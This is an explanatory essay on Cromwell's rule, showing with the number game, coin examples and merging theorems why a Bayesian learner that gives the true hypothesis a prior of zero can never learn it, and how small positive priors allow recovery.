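# Why a Bayesian learner should give every candidate hypothesis a nonzero prior

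## What is Cromwell's rule, and what does it apply to?

Cromwell's rule is the maxim in Bayesian statistics that a claim should not be given probability zero if it might be true, or probability one if it might be false. The reason is that Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, leaves a probability of zero or one unchanged whatever the evidence.

A Bayesian learner (a scientist, say, or a computer program) starts with a set of candidate hypotheses, the hypothesis space, and gives each of them a probability. A degree of belief expressed as a probability is a credence. The credence in a hypothesis before the evidence comes in is its prior, and the credence afterwards is its posterior. The learner also needs the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. For a hypothesis h and data D, Bayes's rule is

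P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D)

or, in words, posterior equals prior times likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the data. To get that last quantity the learner multiplies prior by likelihood for every hypothesis in the space and adds up the results. Dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one. Philosophers call this way of updating conditionalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into steps: drop every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then rescale the survivors by a common factor.

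Suppose a stranger has three coins, two of them fair and one with heads on both sides. The stranger picks one and tosses three heads in a row. An observer who thinks each coin was equally likely to be picked gives the two-headed coin a prior of 1/3. The probability of three heads is 1 with that coin and 1/8 with a fair coin, so the two-headed coin's posterior is (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/8), or 0.8. After ten heads it is 0.998. A second observer, who is sure that the stranger picked a fair coin, gives the two-headed coin a prior of zero, and its posterior stays at zero however many heads come up.

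The general proof takes one line. If P(h) = 0, then

P(h | D) = 0 × P(D | h) / P(D) = 0.

Evidence can't change a prior of one either. The alternatives to h then have a total probability of zero and add nothing to P(D), so P(D) equals P(D | h), the two cancel in Bayes's rule, and the posterior is one. Draper (2020) sets both results as quiz questions in *STAT 131*, a statistics course at Santa Cruz, on the condition that P(D) is above zero. This condition fails when someone is certain of h and then sees something that h rules out. P(D) is then zero, and Bayes's rule gives no answer because it would require dividing by zero.

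Caticha's *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives a simpler example. Someone absolutely sure that Jupiter has no moons may not bother to look through the telescope, or may look, see bright spots and attribute them to an optical illusion.

People may not always keep a zero probability at zero, as Bayes's rule requires. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, reported two decision-making experiments whose results seem inconsistent with that requirement. They proposed a different updating method, based on the mathematics of quantum mechanics, in which a zero probability can change. A reported zero could also be a small probability that someone rounded down. Either way, Cromwell's rule is advice for those who update by Bayes's rule, and it is equally sound however many people do.

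### The letter and the moon

In the summer of 1650, Oliver Cromwell's army was outside Edinburgh. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, he was trying to persuade the Church of Scotland to stop supporting the return of Charles II. The ministers had based their case on the Word of God. On 3 August Cromwell wrote to the Church's General Assembly, asking whether everything they said agreed infallibly with it and begging them to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The letter was printed in London within the year as *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*.

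In the full letter, available online as *Oliver Cromwell on Possibly Being Wrong*, Cromwell also complains that the ministers hid the English army's papers from their own people, while the ministers' papers passed freely among the English soldiers. He expresses complete confidence in the English cause.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) observed that the usual Bayesian axioms allow probabilities of zero, because they require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. He thought it unreasonably rigid to hold out against all possible evidence, so he suggested an extra requirement that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero. Cromwell's rule therefore cannot be derived from the probability calculus.

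In the textbook *Making Decisions*, Lindley illustrated the rule with the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. He advised giving it a small probability, even one in a million, because someone who gives it zero will not change their mind even if an army of astronauts returns with samples of the cheese.

Lindley exempted logic from Cromwell's rule. Someone who has correctly calculated the millionth digit of π may give that digit probability one and the other nine probability zero. Before the calculation, Lindley noted, most people would put the chance that the digit is 7 at 0.1, although the answer is already fixed. This leaves open whether the exemption covers everything that logic settles or only what somebody has worked out. *Logical Induction* (2016) considers reasoners who are still waiting for proofs. It says the obvious extension of Cromwell's rule would forbid extreme probabilities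 for any sentence that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reasoners it constructs do not obey this extension at every stage, but they satisfy a weaker condition. The probabilities they settle on in the long run are above zero for sentences that the axioms do not refute.

### Log odds

Converting probabilities to log odds shows why zero and one differ in kind from the numbers next to them. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. In this form, Bayes's rule is that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of the data if the hypothesis is true divided by their likelihood if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence raises or lowers the log odds by a fixed amount.

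When log odds are calculated in base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to 0 bits, 0.9 to about 3.2, 0.99 to about 6.6 and 0.999999 to about 19.9. Lindley's hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese, with a probability of one in a million, is at about minus 19.9 bits. Twenty independent observations, each twice as likely if the moon is cheese as if it is rock, would raise its odds to slightly better than even.

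Probability one has no place on the log-odds scale, because its odds would be one divided by zero. The log odds grow without limit as the probability approaches one, and fall without limit as it approaches zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* therefore points out that only infinitely strong evidence could move a learner from a finite starting point to certainty, and that odds of 0 to 1 remain 0 to 1 when multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky, in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, goes further than Lindley and would prefer a probability theory without absolute certainty.

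Conditionalisation can still reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero, however high its prior, if the hypothesis gives the data a likelihood of exactly zero. This is harmless when the observation is beyond doubt, but if the observation was a misreading, the learner has permanently ruled out the hypothesis by mistake. A likelihood that leaves some room for error guards against this.

### The number game

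Concept learning is a concrete setting for Cromwell's rule. A concept here is a rule or category, treated as the set of things that fall under it. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* uses the number game to study how people generalise. In this game, the things are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and a hidden computer program accepts some of them and rejects the rest. The learner sees one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, then judges which others it would accept.

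Tenenbaum's model learner has 5,083 hypotheses, of which 5,050 are intervals, such as the numbers from 16 to 23. The other 33 are mathematical: odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. The mathematical hypotheses share half of the prior probability equally. The intervals share the other half, and those of medium length get the most.

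The likelihood depends on how the program chooses the examples. If it picks each one at random from a concept with k members, each member has probability 1/k, and any number outside the concept has probability zero. If all n examples are in the concept, the likelihood is (1/k)^n. Among the concepts that fit the examples, smaller ones therefore get a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

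Suppose the first example is 16. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64; the game leaves out 1). The two concepts have equal priors, so after one example the odds favor "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the odds are that ratio to the fourth power, roughly 4,800 to 1. All four numbers are even, so they don't refute "even numbers", but it would be a strange coincidence for four random even numbers all to be powers of two. To judge whether a new number fits the concept, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the concepts that contain it.

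The eight people in Tenenbaum's experiment behaved much like this. When they saw only 16, they gave most test numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. When they saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every test number close to one if it was a power of two and close to zero if it wasn't.

The size principle depends on how the examples are sampled. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum considers examples that arise independently of the concept, as when the learner picks a number and a teacher says yes or no. Every concept that fits the answers then has a likelihood of 1. Four "yes" answers to 16, 8, 2 and 64 would leave the odds between the powers of two and the even numbers the same as in the prior. To tell the two apart, the learner would have to ask about a number on which they differ, such as 10. A "yes" would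 rule out the powers of two, and a "no" would rule out the even numbers.

The model predicts human answers well, but a hybrid model does better. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a neural network to imitate a 5,084-hypothesis version of the Bayesian model and then tuned it on people's judgments. On sets of examples held back from training, the network's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the original model. Refitting the prior of every hypothesis in the Bayesian model raised its correlation only to 0.67, so Tenenbaum's choice of prior does not fully explain the shortfall. These results do not affect the game's use as an illustration of an ideal learner.

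### Zero, unlisted or merely tiny

The concept "multiples of ten except 50 and 70" is a possible program, and it can relate to a learner in three different ways.

The learner can include "multiples of ten except 50 and 70" with a tiny positive prior, say a millionth of the prior of "multiples of ten". The exception leaves eight members instead of ten, so each random example that fits both concepts multiplies the odds of the smaller one by 10/8. If the program does exclude 50 and 70, the smaller concept becomes slightly more probable than the larger one after 62 examples (repeats allowed), so the very low prior delays the correct conclusion.

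If the learner gives the concept a prior of zero, no number of examples can raise its posterior above zero. The learner can still state the concept and compute that it explains the data far better than its rivals, but multiplying that likelihood by the prior always gives zero.

The concept may instead be missing from the list, as it is in Tenenbaum's model. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the game treat the choice of a hypothesis space as itself a strong prior, one that gives effectively zero probability to many logically possible but unnatural concepts. The numbers from 1 to 100 have about 10^30 subsets, each a logically possible concept. Ellis, in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), points out that the lone example 16 fits "odds but also 16" and "97 and 16" as well as the squares and the powers of two.

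Leaving out sets such as "multiples of ten except 50 and 70" helps a learner generalise. Under the size principle, the set containing only the examples seen so far always scores highest, so a learner with equal priors on all subsets would never generalise. The learner could instead keep such sets and give them lower priors. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides also sketch priors that do this by building complicated concepts out of simple ones and lowering the probability with each added operation.

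A learner that keeps updating over a fixed list makes the same predictions whether it omits a concept or gives it prior zero, but these are different states of mind. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, points out that someone who has never thought of an event has never thought of its negation either, whereas nobody can consistently give both probability zero. A person who gives an event probability zero is certain that it won't happen and would gladly bet against it. In Li's example, American insurers in the 1970s had never considered whether lead paint caused harm, so they held no such view about it.

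Discovering an omitted hypothesis can also change the relative probabilities of the others. Li imagines an urn of red, black and white balls and a bettor, Alex, who cannot tell red from black and does not know that there are red ones. The probability Alex assigned to black was really the probability of black or red. Once somebody explains this, Alex has to split that probability between the two colours, which changes the odds of black against white. Conditionalisation has no step for this split, so adding an unlisted hypothesis requires another procedure.

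### Regular priors and the regularity principle

A regular prior gives nonzero probability to every hypothesis in the hypothesis space. Tenenbaum's prior is regular because it gives nonzero probability to all 5,083 concepts in its space, but that space leaves out nearly every subset of the numbers from 1 to 100. Regularity is relative to the hypothesis space, so a learner can achieve it by leaving hypotheses out of the space.

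Under the regularity principle, a much stronger norm, every possible proposition should get nonzero credence, whether or not anyone has listed it. Some philosophers defend this principle and others reject it. Lindley worded his own rule in both a weaker and a stronger form. The 1980 version requires a regular prior, in which no value of a finite quantity has probability zero. The version that Understanding Uncertainty cites from Lindley's later book of the same name comes close to the full principle, because it reserves probability zero for events that logic can show to be false.

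An example in the 1980 paper shows how the weaker demand leads towards the stronger. A scientist watches a long string of zeros and ones and is certain that it behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. The scientist then allows the coin any bias, with a prior density that is positive everywhere (the closest equivalent of a regular prior when the possible values form a continuum). Now a run of zeros lowers the predicted chance of a one. But if the digits strictly alternate, half of them are ones, and the scientist again gives the next digit about an even chance of being a one, even though the pattern makes it obvious. A model in which each digit depends on the one before fixes that, but fails on a string that repeats 011. Each repair reveals that the previous model gave zero probability to every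 hypothesis outside it. Lindley's practical answer was to work with a simple model, give it a probability near but below one, and be ready to drop it if the data turn out strange.

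## How does a learner recover after favouring the wrong concept?

A Bayesian learner that starts out almost sure of the wrong concept can recover by ordinary updating, as long as the right concept has a positive prior and the evidence tells the two apart. The odds form of Bayes's rule shows how long this takes. For a true hypothesis t, a rival h and data D,

P(t | D) / P(h | D) = [P(t) / P(h)] × [P(D | t) / P(D | h)]

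The overall probability of the data cancels out, so the odds between two hypotheses do not depend on which other hypotheses the learner considers.

Suppose a learner in the number game considers only three concepts. It gives "even numbers" a prior of 0.9, "all numbers" (1 to 100) a prior of 0.099, and "powers of two" a prior of 0.001. The hidden program accepts the powers of two and picks its examples from them at random. The odds start at 900 to 1 in favour of "even numbers" over "powers of two". By the size principle, each example multiplies the odds of the true concept by 50/6, or about 8.3. The odds against the true concept fall from 900 to 108, then to 13, then to 1.6. After the fourth example, they are 5.4 to 1 in its favour.

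| Examples seen | "Even numbers" | "All numbers" | "Powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.940 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.604 | 0.008 | 0.388 |
| 4 | 0.157 | 0.001 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.022 | below 0.001 | 0.978 |

The first example makes the learner slightly more confident in the wrong concept, "even numbers". "All numbers" loses almost half its probability, and most of that goes to "even numbers".

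If "powers of two" had started with a prior of one in a million, with "even numbers" still at 0.9, it would have taken the lead at the seventh example. It would have needed ten examples with a prior of one in a billion, and 109 with a prior of one in 10^100. With a prior of zero, it would never have taken the lead. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) suggests that one could model a child as a learner that gives certain "advanced" concepts a prior of zero. If "powers of two" were among them, that child would still favour "even numbers" after seeing a thousand powers of two.

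### Why a small prior costs so little

Taking logarithms of the odds gives a general rule. Each observation x lowers the log odds against the true hypothesis by log [P(x | t) / P(x | h)]. When t generates the data, the average size of this reduction is

KL(t, h) = Σ P(x | t) × log [P(x | t) / P(x | h)]

where the sum runs over all possible observations. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average log-likelihood advantage per observation of the true distribution over another one. After n observations the total reduction is roughly n times the KL divergence, so the true hypothesis draws level when

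n ≈ log(initial odds against t) / KL(t, h).

In the worked example, the initial odds of 900 to 1 come to 9.8 bits, and each example supplies 3.06 bits. Dividing gives 3.2, so the lead changes at the fourth example. The same division explains why "multiples of ten except 50 and 70", which started with a millionth of the prior of "multiples of ten", needed 62 examples to overtake it. Each of those examples supplied only a factor of 10/8, or 0.32 bits.

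The prior enters this formula only through its logarithm, so making it a thousand times smaller adds about 10 bits to the initial deficit, and the learner needs just over three more examples to recover. *Bayesian Concept Learning*, a course page based on Murphy's later textbook, explains that "data overwhelms the prior" because the likelihood depends exponentially on the number of examples while the prior stays constant.

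A small prior on the true concept, t, can also do only limited total harm to the learner's forecasts. The probability the learner gives to the whole sequence of data, D, is a sum over hypotheses that includes the term P(t) × P(D | t), so it is at least as large as that term. If each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the learner's total score can never fall more than log(1/P(t)) behind that of someone who knew the true concept from the start. This limit is about 10 bits for a prior of one in a thousand and about 20 bits for one in a million, however much data the learner sees.

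In the worked example every observation carries the same weight, but usually the weight varies and the rule is only approximate. *Learning as conditional inference*, a tutorial chapter, considers a coin that is either fair or a trick coin that lands heads 95% of the time. The trick coin has a prior of 1 in 1,000. Each head multiplies its odds by 1.9, so after five heads in a row the odds are still about 40 to 1 against it. Eleven heads in a row would make it more probable than the fair coin. But a trick coin also lands tails once in twenty tosses on average, and each tail divides its odds by ten. Allowing for these tails, the KL divergence is 0.71 bits per toss, and the trick coin typically needs about 14 tosses to become as probable as the fair one.

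KL divergence also depends on which hypothesis is true. If the program accepted all the even numbers and the learner favoured "powers of two", 44 of the 50 possible examples would rule out "powers of two". A learner whose concept is too narrow will therefore usually find out at once, whereas one whose concept is too broad sees only examples that fit it and has to notice that they are oddly concentrated.

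A low prior can keep a learner from favouring an unnatural concept until the evidence refutes it. Murphy's example is "powers of two except 32", which gives the data 16, 8, 2 and 64 a higher likelihood than "powers of two" does, by a factor of (6/5)^4, or about two. If the true concept is "powers of two", 32 will eventually appear in the data and rule out the unnatural concept.

### When a small prior still matters

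If the examples stop early, the prior largely decides the outcome. After two examples, the learner in the table gives the true concept a probability of 0.07. If its prior for that concept had been one in a million, the probability would be 0.00008.

The stakes also matter. Lucas (2019), in *A Bayesian model of concept learning*, asks students to imagine that a coin that might be two-headed has landed heads four times in a row, and whether they would then take an even bet on another head, risk £8 to gain £1, or risk their life to gain £1. Anyone who gives the two-headed coin a positive prior can accept the even bet. The £8 bet makes money on average only if the next head has a probability above 8/9, which requires a prior of at least 0.18. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would put the next head at 0.51 and should refuse. Four more heads would change little for that person, although a long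 enough run would eventually make the bet worth taking. A learner who loses £8 in the meantime can still use later evidence to correct the mistake, but a learner who dies can't.

Recovery is slow when each observation provides only weak evidence. Suppose the trick coin lands heads 51% of the time. The KL divergence from a fair coin is then about 0.0003 bits per toss. Starting from a prior of 1 in 1,000, the trick coin needs about 34,500 tosses to become as probable as the fair coin, and every further thousandfold cut in its prior adds another 34,500. The delay still grows logarithmically as the prior shrinks, but each halving of the prior adds about 3,500 tosses.

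### Hypotheses that the data cannot tell apart

If the KL divergence between the true concept and the favoured one is zero, no amount of data of the same kind will help the learner tell them apart. For example, someone who hears the results of a coin's tosses over the telephone can learn its bias as precisely as they like, but "a 10p coin that lands heads 70% of the time" and "a 50p coin that lands heads 70% of the time" give every sequence of results the same probability. The likelihood ratio is always one, so the odds between these two hypotheses stay where the prior put them. If the listener thinks 50p coins are more often biased, evidence of bias will change their view of the denomination somewhat, but once they know the bias, further tosses won't change it. To learn more about the denomination, they need a different kind of evidence, such as a look at the coin.

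The number game has cases like this as well. "Powers of two" and "divisors of 64 other than 1" describe the same six numbers between 1 and 100, so a learner that can't choose between them makes no mistakes in the game. The choice would matter if somebody extended the range to 200, because 128 is a power of two but not a divisor of 64.

Two hypotheses can also make different predictions in general but agree on every example the learner sees. If the learner picks the numbers itself and asks the teacher only about powers of two, "even numbers" stays ahead by 900 to 1. Murphy gives a version with three equally weighted concepts: the powers of two, the even numbers and all numbers below 100. After "yes" answers to 16, 8, 2 and 64, this learner gives 88 a 2/3 chance of belonging and 87 a 1/3 chance. Asking about more powers of two will never change those figures.

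A learner can recover by asking better questions. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models people as choosing the experiment with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one they expect to change their beliefs most. For the learner with priors of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, asking about 16 has an expected gain of zero, because all three concepts contain it. Asking about 10 has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits, because the learner is almost certain that the answer will be yes. Asking about 7 has an expected gain of 0.47 bits, because it separates "even numbers" from "all numbers". So the learner asks about 7 first, and the "no" eliminates "all numbers". The only useful questions left are ones like 10, and a second "no" eliminates "even numbers", so two well-chosen questions achieve more than four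 random examples.

This route also depends on a positive prior. A learner that gave "powers of two" a prior of zero would be certain of "even numbers" after the first answer. It would expect to learn nothing from further questions, so it would have no reason to ask about 10.

A learner can also be wrong about how the examples are chosen. Suppose the program accepts every even number, but a teacher happens to show only powers of two. If the learner assumes random sampling, its probabilities will match those in the table, reaching 0.842 for the wrong concept after four examples and rising with each one after that. Its prior for the true concept was 0.9, so the error comes entirely from the likelihood.

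### Zero likelihoods and assumed noise

A likelihood of zero excludes a hypothesis as firmly as a prior of zero. Suppose the learner has seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 and favours "powers of two" when the program shows 17 by mistake. In a noise-free model, both "powers of two" and "even numbers" give 17 a probability of zero, so the probability of "all numbers", which had fallen to 0.001, jumps to one. It will stay at one even if the next thousand examples are all powers of two, because the other two concepts now have a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero.

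Suppose the learner now allows for error by assuming that 5% of examples come at random from the whole range of 1 to 100, whatever the concept. The number 17 then has a probability of 0.05 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000, under "powers of two", compared with 1 in 100 under "all numbers". Seeing 17 therefore lowers the odds of "powers of two" against "all numbers" by a factor of 20. The next power of two raises those odds by a factor of about 16, so one such example roughly restores them. Seeing 17 doesn't change the odds between "powers of two" and "even numbers", because both give it the same probability.

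This protection barely slows learning. Each good example now favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of 8.1 instead of 8.3, and "powers of two" still takes the lead at the fourth example. The assumed error rate does not need to be accurate either, because the number of good examples needed to recover grows only logarithmically as the assumed rate shrinks, just as it does with a small prior. A learner that allowed for only one error in a million would need about five good examples to recover from the 17. If the program did accept all numbers, the 17 would be the first of many odd numbers, and each further one would divide the odds of "powers of two" by 20 again.

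Models of human learning include such allowances. Piriyakulkij and colleagues initially assume that 1% of number-game examples carry the wrong label, then adjust the figure to fit people's answers. Murphy describes a learner that also works out which data points are errors. It infers the range of healthy levels of a substance, such as cholesterol, from healthy patients' readings. The learner computes a posterior for every way of dividing the readings into genuine ones and outliers. Treating a reading as an outlier carries a penalty, because outliers are rare, but it may allow a much narrower range, which gives the remaining readings a higher likelihood.

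Suppose four readings lie between 40 and 46 on a 100-point scale, and the learner gives outliers a probability of 5%. By Murphy's formula, the odds are about 24 to 1 that a fifth reading of 90 is an outlier. After another reading just below 90, the odds are about even. After a third such reading, they are about 30 to 1 in favour of a range wide enough to include all the readings. So the learner can dismiss a single stray reading and still change its mind when more arrive.

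### How people move between number concepts

In Tenenbaum's number-game experiment, participants rated 30 test numbers for each set of one or four examples, starting with the single-example sets. Some sets fit a simple rule, while others, such as 16, 23, 19 and 20, contained numbers that were similar only in size. For the latter, ratings declined gradually with distance from the examples and fell below 0.5 about two or three numbers beyond them. The Bayesian model matched the participants' ratings closely, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). A version that ignored how many numbers each concept contained reached 0.74, and one that always chose the smallest fitting concept, without averaging over the alternatives, reached 0.47.

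People also settled on a concept faster in some tasks than in others, much as the KL rule would suggest. In a word-learning experiment that Tenenbaum describes, participants saw an unfamiliar name applied to three dalmatians, three dogs of various breeds, or three different animals. The candidate categories differed greatly in size, and three examples were enough for participants to settle on the narrowest one that fitted. In another task, people guessed a rectangle of healthy insulin and cholesterol levels from dots on a screen. Many slightly different rectangles fitted almost equally well, and people took around 50 examples to converge.

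A larger dataset gives Tenenbaum's model mixed support. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), in *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, published 272,700 yes-or-no judgments about whether a number was likely to belong with a given set. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared these judgments with several Bayesian models, using a measure of divergence where zero is a perfect match. Tenenbaum's model scored 0.36. Replacing its average over concepts with the single most probable concept raised the divergence to 0.60, so people seem to consider several concepts at once. But a version that ignored the size of the concepts fit slightly better than Tenenbaum's model, with a divergence of 0.33.

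That last result matters for the worked example, where the learner recovers only because "powers of two" is smaller than "even numbers". The result conflicts with Tenenbaum's finding that the size-blind version fitted worse. This may be partly because the larger dataset includes many sets with a single number, and Tenenbaum also found that the size-blind version did well on those. It is still unclear how much weight people give to the coincidence that every example is a power of two.

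People also overlook concepts that a formal model includes. For the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model that Lake and colleagues tested gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 0.53, but most people either miss that concept or find it unconvincing. People also don't always commit to a rule that fits the examples. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgments, highlights a case from Bigelow and Piantadosi's data with the examples 15, 39 and 35. Only 18% of the 11 participants thought 41 was likely to come next, though all three examples are odd. Three leading language models answered yes on every run, with the explanation that 41 is odd too. *CogGym* chose this case for its stark disagreement, so it is not typical.

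Unlike these experiments, one by Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017), which Piriyakulkij and colleagues analyse, tracked how people changed their minds from one example to the next. Two groups saw the same seven numbers one at a time, but in different orders. One group saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39, and the other saw 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31 and 39. An ideal Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent draws must end up with the same beliefs in both cases, because the product of the likelihoods doesn't depend on their order.

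People's conclusions depended on when they saw 31. Those who saw it early settled on something like "numbers around 30" and kept to it even when the later examples were all multiples of three. Those who saw it late settled on "multiples of three" and disregarded the 31. With the 5% allowance for error used above, the seven numbers favour "21 to 39" over "multiples of three" by about 2,700 to 1 before priors are included, so under those assumptions the second group failed to recover. Some participants also had to memorise three unrelated numbers during the task, which strengthened the second group's attachment to its first idea but made almost no difference to the first group.

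Limited memory could explain both effects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues propose a model that keeps a short list of candidate concepts, drops the improbable ones as examples arrive, and uses a language model to suggest replacements. It reproduces the effect of order, and cutting the list from 70 candidates to 20 reproduces the effect of the memory task. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, found similar order effects with more complex concepts. They attribute these effects to people's habit of storing earlier conclusions and building later ones from them, and report that a standard Bayesian model does not produce the effects.

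If a learner keeps only a short list of concepts, a concept with a positive prior can still end up with zero probability. Once it drops off the list, further evidence for it can't raise its probability until it returns to the list.

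## What is guaranteed once the truth has a positive prior?

Suppose a learner never drops a hypothesis from its list, the hypothesis space is finite or countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and the true hypothesis has a positive prior. Then, with probability one, the learner's forecasts become as good as those of someone who knew the truth from the start. People with limited memories lack this guarantee. Even with it, the learner may never find out which hypothesis is true, and there is no fixed time by which its forecasts must become that good.

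A hypothesis here is a probability distribution over everything the learner might ever observe. The observations need not be independent, so a hypothesis about the weather can make tomorrow's chance of rain depend on the whole record so far.

### A limit on total loss

The limit on the harm that a small prior could do in the number game also holds in this more general setting. Let w be the prior of the true hypothesis, T(D) the probability of data D according to that hypothesis, and P(D) the learner's own probability for D. P(D) is an average over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and w × T(D) is one of its terms, so

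P(D) ≥ w × T(D).

Now charge each forecast a log loss, which is the natural logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. The learner's excess loss, compared with someone who knew the truth, is then limited:

ln [T(D) / P(D)] ≤ ln(1/w).

If w is 0.001, the limit is about 6.9 nats for the whole of an unlimited future. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

The limit holds for every sequence of data, so it also holds on average over the sequences that the truth might generate. On average, the excess loss at each step is the KL divergence between the true forecast and the learner's, which is never negative. An infinite series of nonnegative numbers can total less than 6.9 only if the numbers shrink towards zero. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses this limit to prove that the learner's forecasts converge to the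 true probabilities with probability one.

For yes-or-no observations, a forecast that is wrong by 0.1 or more has an expected excess loss of at least 0.02 nats. A learner with w = 0.001 will therefore make at most 345 such forecasts on average, however long it runs. Hutter calls this kind of convergence "rapid", which describes the number of bad forecasts, not how early they stop.

If the true hypothesis is deterministic, the limit is stricter. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol it considers most probable. Whenever it guesses wrong, it had given the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so P(D) falls by at least half. But P(D) never falls below w, so the number of wrong guesses is at most the base-2 logarithm of 1/w, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. With w = 0.001, the learner makes at most nine mistakes in total.

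Hutter also bounds the loss from decisions, provided that each loss lies between 0 and 1. The square root of the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best informed decision-maker, who knows the truth, by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), or about 3.7 for w = 0.001. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and the informed decision-maker expects 100 mistakes, the learner expects at most about 188. If the informed decision-maker expects 10,000 over a longer period, the learner expects at most about 10,760. The gap can grow, but it shrinks relative to the informed decision-maker's total as that total grows.

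### Merging

These results concern one observation at a time, but in 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the whole future. It requires the true distribution T to be absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's distribution P, which means that every event with positive probability under T also has positive probability under P. These events include some that no finite number of observations could confirm or rule out, such as "the share of heads converges to 0.7".

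The theorem compares the probabilities that T and P give to future events after both are conditioned on the same data. The largest difference over all events is the total variation distance. If T is absolutely continuous with respect to P, this distance goes to zero with probability one under T. This kind of convergence is called strong merging.

A positive prior satisfies the condition. The learner's probability for any event A is also a weighted average, so P(A) ≥ w × T(A), and P(A) is above zero whenever T(A) is. Following game theorists, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) say in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that the learner's distribution holds a "grain of the truth".

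Absolute continuity is a weaker condition than a positive prior. In one of Leike's examples, a learner is certain that a coin is fair, but the coin lands heads two times in three until its first tail and is fair from then on. The true hypothesis has a prior of zero, but the first tail comes with probability one, and after it the learner's forecasts are exactly right.

A learner can give every finite sequence of data a positive probability and still never learn the truth. Suppose the learner is certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time, but it actually lands heads two-thirds of the time. Every finite sequence of flips has a positive probability for this learner, yet the learner will keep predicting heads with probability one third, however many flips it sees. The true probability that the share of heads ends up above a half is one, but the learner gives that event probability zero.

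QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem in full, and the proof is simpler when the truth has a positive prior. The proof follows the ratio Z = T(D)/P(D) as data accumulate. By Bayes's rule, w × Z is the posterior of the true hypothesis. A Bayesian learner's current posterior always equals the posterior it expects to have next, because a learner who expected to become more confident should already be more confident. Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale. A martingale that stays between fixed limits converges with probability one. A posterior stays between zero and one, so w × Z converges, and so does Z.

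The total variation distance equals the learner's expected absolute further change in Z, divided by 2Z. As Z settles, this expected change goes to zero. By absolute continuity, any event that has probability one for the learner also has probability one under the truth, and Z settles at a number above zero when the truth generates the data. The distance therefore goes to zero as well.

Strong merging lets a learner become confident in a generalisation about infinitely many cases. Leike's example is the claim that all ravens are black, which no finite number of black ravens can prove. But if the claim is true and the distribution that generates the observations has a positive prior, the learner's probability for the claim converges to one.

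Weak merging requires only that the learner's probabilities for the next observation, or for any fixed number of upcoming observations, converge to the true ones. Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, studied several senses of merging to learn when players in infinite games reach an equilibrium.

Laplace's rule merges weakly but not strongly. It puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which is the forecast of a learner with a uniform prior over all possible biases. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the forecast converges to 0.7. But this learner gives probability zero to the event that the share of heads converges to exactly 0.7, and no data will change that, so the total variation distance stays at one. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply because the uniform prior gives each single bias probability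 zero.

Even when two distributions do merge strongly, they can agree about the next observation long before they agree about the whole future. QuantEcon simulates two learners who watch the same coin, one expecting mostly tails and the other mostly heads. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for heads on the next toss differ by only about 0.01. But the total variation distance is still 0.23, so their probabilities for some event about the infinite future differ by that much.

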